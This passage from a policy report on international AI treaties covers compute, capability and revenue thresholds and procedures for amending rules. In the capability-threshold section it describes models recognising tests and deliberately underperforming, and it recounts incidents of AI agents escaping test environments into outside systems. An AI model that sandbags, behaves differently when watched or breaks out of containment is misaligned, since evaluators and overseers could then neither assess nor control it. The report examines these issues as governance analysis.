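| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,000 | 3.3 years |
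| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 1 year |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, for two weeks | 7 months |

Today the run would need about 32,000 chips, enough for satellites to find the data centre reliably. Even at the threefold rate, the number needed would fall below 10,000 in little more than a year, and satellite detection is unreliable below that level. Lowering the legal limit to keep up would therefore not be enough, because inspectors might be unable to enforce it.

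The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3- to 1.8-fold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists this with two other estimates of three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

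Later estimates are mostly higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold improvement, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Developers publish too little about their compute to allow a firmer estimate, and none of the estimates fully captures gains made after the initial training.

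MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given capability falls. This rate may be the most relevant for a treaty, because a follower repeating the leaders' work can use what they have learned. But the estimate depends on subjective weights, and a rate measured over a short period may not last three years.

Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older neural network design to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The gain was larger for models trained with more compute. A limit might therefore work for several years and then fail quickly after one discovery, possibly sooner for large models than for small ones. However, the experiments were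 small, and the result for large models is an extrapolation.

Falling hardware prices make the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines the threefold estimate with an increase in compute per dollar of about 1.3 times a year. At those rates, the cost of a given capability falls almost fourfold a year, so more groups could afford to break the rules each year.

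A fixed limit can become too strict at the same time. Frontier developers have doubled their training compute about every six months. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would grow 64-fold, from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and fairly ordinary models would exceed the old limit. A body would have to raise its limit to supervise only the frontier, but lower it to contain a particular dangerous capability.

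### Compute spent outside the main training run

A developer can also improve a model without a larger training run. Ansari describes four ways to get round a training limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model and spending more compute while the model runs. California's rule and the draft treaty deal with fine-tuning, but the EU Act and the revoked American order impose no duties based on the compute a model uses while it runs.

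Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and its user can recognise a correct answer. In 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Repeated attempts therefore make the model far more useful without more training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. People can also connect a model to tools and memory so that it can carry out long tasks it could not complete alone.

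Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, saves compute too. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its compute. A rule could also count the larger model's compute, but a regulator would first have to find out which model produced the answers.

A body could try to monitor running models instead. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing this and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, as a second person checked only seven of them.

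### Thresholds based on tested capability

The Call for Control proposes that states meet when models cross capability thresholds. These thresholds address the concern more directly than counting FLOP, since they would cover a small model that can design a weapon but not a large harmless one. However, a model can't be tested until it has been built, and the approach relies on tests that work.

Tests soon stop distinguishing between strong models. If one model solves 98% of the problems and a much better one solves 99%, their scores are almost the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that most such tests reach this point within years or even months. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and its result for an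 early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". An international body therefore could not have used those tasks to apply a treaty threshold of 40 hours.

Combining many tests helps only partly. Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and used simulated data to see whether the scale would reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. Under realistic conditions it did so within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so a body that convened governments on every alarm would often do so needlessly. A single scale can also hide a model's strength in one area. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall score predicted and worse on a test involving images. A model with an average score might still be exceptionally good at finding software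 flaws.

Results also depend on how hard the evaluators try. Prompt wording, tools and compute can all change a model's score, so an attacker with more time may get more out of the model than the official evaluators did.

A model may also behave differently when being tested. Tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or unusually tidy instructions. A model that acts cautiously only when it recognises these features will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately fails tests could stay below a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers can make tasks more realistic, but the Hugging Face incident shows the risk of giving a model under test a route to real systems.

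### Thresholds based on a developer's size

California imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised this figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded models below the compute threshold.

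The purpose is to spare smaller companies, which can less easily afford evaluations. Revenue is also easy to check where companies publish audited accounts.

But revenue does not measure what a company's model can do. A new company with billions of dollars from investors may have almost no sales, and California's rule uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer can release a model before the heavier duties apply. The weakness would be greater in a treaty, because a military laboratory has no revenue and a state-owned company may not publish reliable accounts. Used alone, a revenue threshold would also cover a supermarket chain that trained a harmless model to predict its sales. California avoids this by requiring high training compute as well.

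### Combining thresholds

| Threshold | Covers too much when | Covers too little when |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training runs grow and ordinary models pass the limit | Methods improve, or developers spend compute after training or while a model runs |
| Tested capability | The test is so easy that harmless models also pass | The test ends below the dangerous level, the evaluators miss an ability or the model hides it |
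| Developer's revenue | A rich company trains a harmless model | A start-up or government laboratory builds a dangerous one |

A body can offset some of these failures by combining thresholds, but the result depends heavily on whether a model has to cross one threshold or all of them. Suppose a compute limit misses 30% of dangerous models and a capability test misses 20%, independently of each other. The body then misses 6% of dangerous models if crossing either threshold is enough, and 44% if a model has to cross both. However, the either-or rule also covers more harmless models. If the compute limit wrongly covers 10% of them and the test 15%, again independently, the either-or rule covers 23.5%, compared with 1.5% when both are required. In practice the errors would overlap, because a small, efficient model can fall below a compute limit and also attract fewer testers.

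Heavier duties do more harm to developers that are wrongly included. A body could therefore ask for a short report from any developer that crosses either threshold, and use those reports to choose which models to test thoroughly. Ansari likewise considers training compute a useful first filter but not enough on its own. The body could then use the test results to decide where to carry out intrusive inspections, provided that it also kept the right to examine a model below both thresholds after a serious incident.

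## How a body's rules can be changed as AI advances

A threshold that becomes outdated in two or three years is manageable if a body can replace it in a few months. Most treaties take much longer to change because each government wants a say before a new rule binds it. Negotiators have shortened the process by requiring less consent, for instance by counting silence as agreement or letting a majority bind everyone else.

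### Five ways to change an agreed rule

Full amendment is usually the slowest procedure, because governments have to agree twice, first in a vote and then by formally accepting the change at home. On 4 November 1993 the assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, voted to enlarge its governing council. The change could take effect only 12 months after two thirds of the members had accepted it. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, it took effect on 7 November 2002, nine years after the vote. Another change to the same treaty, adopted in December 2021, was still not in force in July 2026.

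The chemical weapons treaty is even harder to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the members must support holding an amendment conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment and none against it, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

Shipping states invented tacit acceptance, in which a change binds every party except those that object by a deadline, because amendments that needed states' express acceptance were failing. IMO's *Conventions* recounts that they adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, and that none received enough acceptances to take effect. Under the convention that replaced it in 1974, most technical amendments take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The deadline for objecting is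 normally two years, but a two-thirds vote can shorten it to one. The whole process generally takes 18 to 24 months.

For example, governments adopted the ship security code in December 2002 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it took effect 19 months later, on 1 July 2004. Ports can detain or turn away a ship without a valid certificate, as IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security* explains, so shipowners had a strong reason to comply whatever their government thought of the code. An AI treaty that copied the tonnage clause but counted computing power instead would work less well, because the United States has 75% of the computing power that the UN panel counted and could block every amendment alone.

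The ozone treaty lets members tighten limits by a procedure called adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal six months before a meeting, where members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds all members, even those that voted against it. Members adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, which took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

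Originally, the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The members replaced this condition with the double majority, which gave developing countries more influence. In an AI treaty, a double majority of frontier states and other states could give the United States and China each a veto. If they were the only frontier states, a majority of that group would require both.

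States could accept binding adjustments because they knew roughly what they were agreeing to. An adjustment can change the amounts and dates for chemicals the treaty already controls, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. An AI body with the same power could lower an existing compute limit but could not introduce a new kind of duty.

The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. They revise their shared lists by unanimous agreement at annual meetings, and each government then has to write the changes into its own law. In December 2013 they added software used to break into computers. The EU adopted the new controls within about a year, but American security researchers objected that a draft US rule would restrict the tools they used to find and report flaws.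 The members narrowed the entry in 2017, and the United States published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after members agreed to add the software.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most Wassenaar members have imposed sanctions on Russia while needing its agreement to update the common control lists. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has blocked updates. Some members have responded by setting their own controls. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived licences for exports to countries with equivalent controls. This was faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but exporters had to follow rules that were not on the common lists.

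| Procedure | Who must agree | Who may opt out | Example | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | In the IMO, two thirds in a vote, then two thirds by formal acceptance | Depends on the treaty | Council seats, 1993 | 9 years |
| Tacit acceptance | Two thirds of those voting, without too many later objections | States that object in time | Ship security code, 2002 | 19 months |
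| Ozone adjustment | Everyone, or two thirds with a majority of both groups | Nobody | Vienna adjustments, 1995 | 8 months |
| Change to the chemical schedules | The Executive Council, if no member objects; otherwise the annual conference | Nobody | Novichok nerve agents, 2019 | 6 months |
| Wassenaar list | All members | Any member, since the lists are not legally binding | Intrusion software, 2013 | About 1 year in the EU, almost 8 in the United States |

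### Shipping's dispute over silence as consent

Tacit acceptance speeds up a change only after governments have adopted it. In April 2025 IMO members approved draft rules that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that when members met in October to adopt the rules, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance, so that silence would no longer count as consent.

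The United States had called the IMO's net-zero plan a "global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organisation", according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed*. It had also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the carbon charge. IMO members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn the talks for a year. On 4 December 2026 they ended another meeting without adopting the rules. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the outline for a new text would bring the rules into force in 2029, two years later than planned.

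The dispute also delayed a less controversial measure. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* notes that members had been due at the same October meeting to adopt limits on other air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. They adopted those limits in spring 2026, and the amendment takes effect on 1 September 2027. Tacit acceptance therefore still works when few governments object to the substance of an amendment.

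Some delegations now argue that mandatory payments do not belong in the pollution treaty's annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The shipping association BIMCO (2025) reported that, according to the IMO's lawyers, the treaty's members could decide to include them. Even if the lawyers are right, a government that agreed to let silence count as consent for sulphur limits did not clearly agree to the same for a worldwide charge. An AI body would meet the same objection if it stopped a training run using a procedure meant for technical updates.

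### From the Salisbury poisoning to new chemical schedules

The chemical weapons treaty has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, the lists that determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors check. The director evaluates a proposal within 60 days of receiving it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects in the next 90 days, it is approved and takes effect 180 days after the director notifies members. The process takes about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the next annual conference of all members, which can decide by a vote.

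States first used this procedure after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England. The poison was a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reconstructs the negotiations, and OPCW (2020) gives the final two dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
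|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The poisoning in Salisbury | – |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose new entries | 226 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends their proposal | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 85 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the proposal and a revised Russian one | 232 |
| 10 December 2019 | The director notifies members | 13 |
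| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 180 |

The change took 826 days, or about 27 months. More than seven months passed before any state made a formal proposal. The Council had discussed the poisoning within nine days, and Guatemala had suggested a possible change to the schedules on 4 April. Several governments asked the OPCW's staff to draft a proposal. Kelle writes that these governments did not fully appreciate that it had to come from a member state. Without Russia's objection, the entries could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier.

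Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if governments began writing a rule for models that could complete one-hour tasks and it took effect 27 months later, models might by then be completing tasks of about 108 hours (6.75 doublings). This is only an illustration, because METR's measure of task length is already unreliable above 16 hours and a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous.

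Novichoks were already illegal before they were listed, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical kept for a hostile purpose, but the delay postponed the declarations and inspections that follow from listing. The new list was also soon incomplete. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list.

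### Designs meant for speed

An AI treaty could allow a technical committee to change thresholds itself. Governments would consent once, when they wrote the committee's mandate, and would give up the right to approve each later change. Similarly, the European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months.

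An American government that complains of unaccountable UN organisations would object to such a committee, and so would countries with no expert on it. A treaty could reassure them by limiting each change to, say, a factor of ten and letting two thirds of the member states reverse it. But the more a committee can decide, the more reason states and firms have to interfere with its appointments.

Rules that expire unless members renew them are easier to adopt, because a doubtful government knows that a mistake will not bind it for long. But a minority able to block renewal can end such a rule without the consent of the states that want to keep it, as Russia did with the joint UN-OPCW team in Syria. Even a rule with a 90% chance of passing each annual renewal would have only a 59% chance of surviving five. A state that had given up a training programme in return for its rival's restraint would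 object to that risk, as would a company that had paid to comply.

A threshold could instead follow a published index automatically. Suppose a treaty lowered its compute limit threefold each year to allow for better algorithms. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If algorithms actually improved sixfold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take only 2.8 × 10^24, a quarter of the new limit, and developers could build it outside the rules. If algorithms improved only 1.8-fold a year, the same capability would take 3.1 × 10^25, and the limit would restrict models well short of that capability.

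If a threshold were indexed, governments would no longer approve each new value. They would probably argue instead over who calculates the index. Those whose developers were just below the limit would have the most reason to object. An index based on test results would also give developers a reason to do badly on the tests.

Requiring emergency meetings takes away the least state consent. A treaty could require states to meet within two weeks of a serious incident, so that no government could keep it off the agenda, but each could still vote against a new rule. The country where the incident began would probably object, especially if the meeting might reveal a company's secrets. Meetings alone do not produce rules, though. The OPCW's Executive Council discussed the Salisbury poisoning at three meetings by 18 April 2018, six months before the formal proposal. An emergency meeting would achieve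 more if it could adopt a temporary rule by majority vote, but outvoted states would then be bound by a rule they had opposed.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. No AI treaty existed, but suppose one had been in force and a government had proposed a new rule on 21 September, the day of the Call for Control. The rule would have required developers to isolate tests of hacking ability from outside networks and report any escape within 72 hours.

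The table gives the earliest date on which each procedure could have brought this rule into effect. The dates for existing procedures are based on their deadlines or on the examples above. The dates for the faster designs assume a three-month objection period for the committee and a quick vote at the emergency meeting.

| Procedure | Earliest date in effect | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
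| Full amendment, at the pace of the IMO's 1993 change | After September 2035 | Two thirds of members formally accepting it |
| Tacit acceptance | September 2028 | Too few objections to block it |
| Ozone-style adjustment | September 2027 | A conveniently timed meeting, and a treaty that already regulated how developers isolate tests |
| Chemical schedules procedure | September 2027, or May 2028 after an objection like Russia's | Members treating the rule as a technical matter |
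| Wassenaar-style list | December 2026 for the list, later for national laws | Every member agreeing |
| Technical committee | End of 2026 | A mandate that covers test conditions |
| Threshold tied to an index | Never | – |
| Emergency meeting with power to adopt temporary rules | Autumn 2026 | A majority vote, and renewal when the rule expires |

Only the committee and the emergency meeting could have produced a binding rule in 2026. The committee would also have failed if it could only change compute thresholds, and an index would have been useless, because the problem was how OpenAI contained the test, not how much compute it had used to train the model.

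Under tacit acceptance, the United States, where OpenAI is based, could exempt itself from a rule by objecting in time, even if the rule took effect for other countries. A procedure that bound every member would avoid this gap, but the United States would be less likely to join a treaty with such a procedure.

By early December governments had responded with voluntary texts, including the White House accord and the Paris Declaration, but no binding international rule. Meanwhile, other cases became public. In September, according to Biometric Update, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Anthropic separately reported that models under evaluation had reached other organisations' systems after a configuration error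 gave them internet access.

### The case for changing rules slowly

These later cases also support waiting. All the incidents that Biometric Update describes happened during testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, governments might well have started by requiring more testing before release, as the Call for Control does. More tests in badly isolated environments could have caused more escapes, and the need for a separate rule on isolation became clear only after several cases.

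Novichoks are another example of evidence arriving late. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, but the published chemical structures contradicted each other and nobody could verify which were real, so a quick decision could have listed the wrong chemicals. The eight-month delay caused by Russia's objection was also useful. The Council had rejected Russia's own proposal, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for listing. Russia revised it, and the conference adopted by consensus both the revised proposal and the one Russia had objected to. Russia, which Britain blamed for the poisoning, had then accepted the new list, which a quick vote against it would not have achieved.

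Slow procedures also protect states and firms from arbitrary decisions. The US order against Anthropic in June left users abroad with no obvious way to have the evidence reviewed. An international body that could act as quickly might make similar mistakes on a larger scale.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued against forcing a vote on shipping emissions because countries that lose a vote still have to help write the guidelines and arrange verification, and they may do so badly or not at all. According to Gao, he argued that countries achieve more over time if they first find common ground. This argument would be at least as strong for AI, because inspectors would need the cooperation of the countries with the most compute.

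But delay favours governments that benefit from having no rule, since they can get what they want by prolonging the talks. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* points out that large ships last about 25 years, so ships ordered now will still be in use around 2050. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his island country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. In AI, a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights during the delay, and no later rule could get them back.

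The more harm a mistaken rule could do, the more delay is acceptable before adopting it. A permanent ban on a type of training could prevent years of useful research, so states have good reason to demand evidence and a chance to refuse. A duty to report escaped AI agents places little burden on developers, and members could drop it after a year if the reports proved useless. A committee or an emergency meeting could reasonably impose that duty without waiting for every government to agree.
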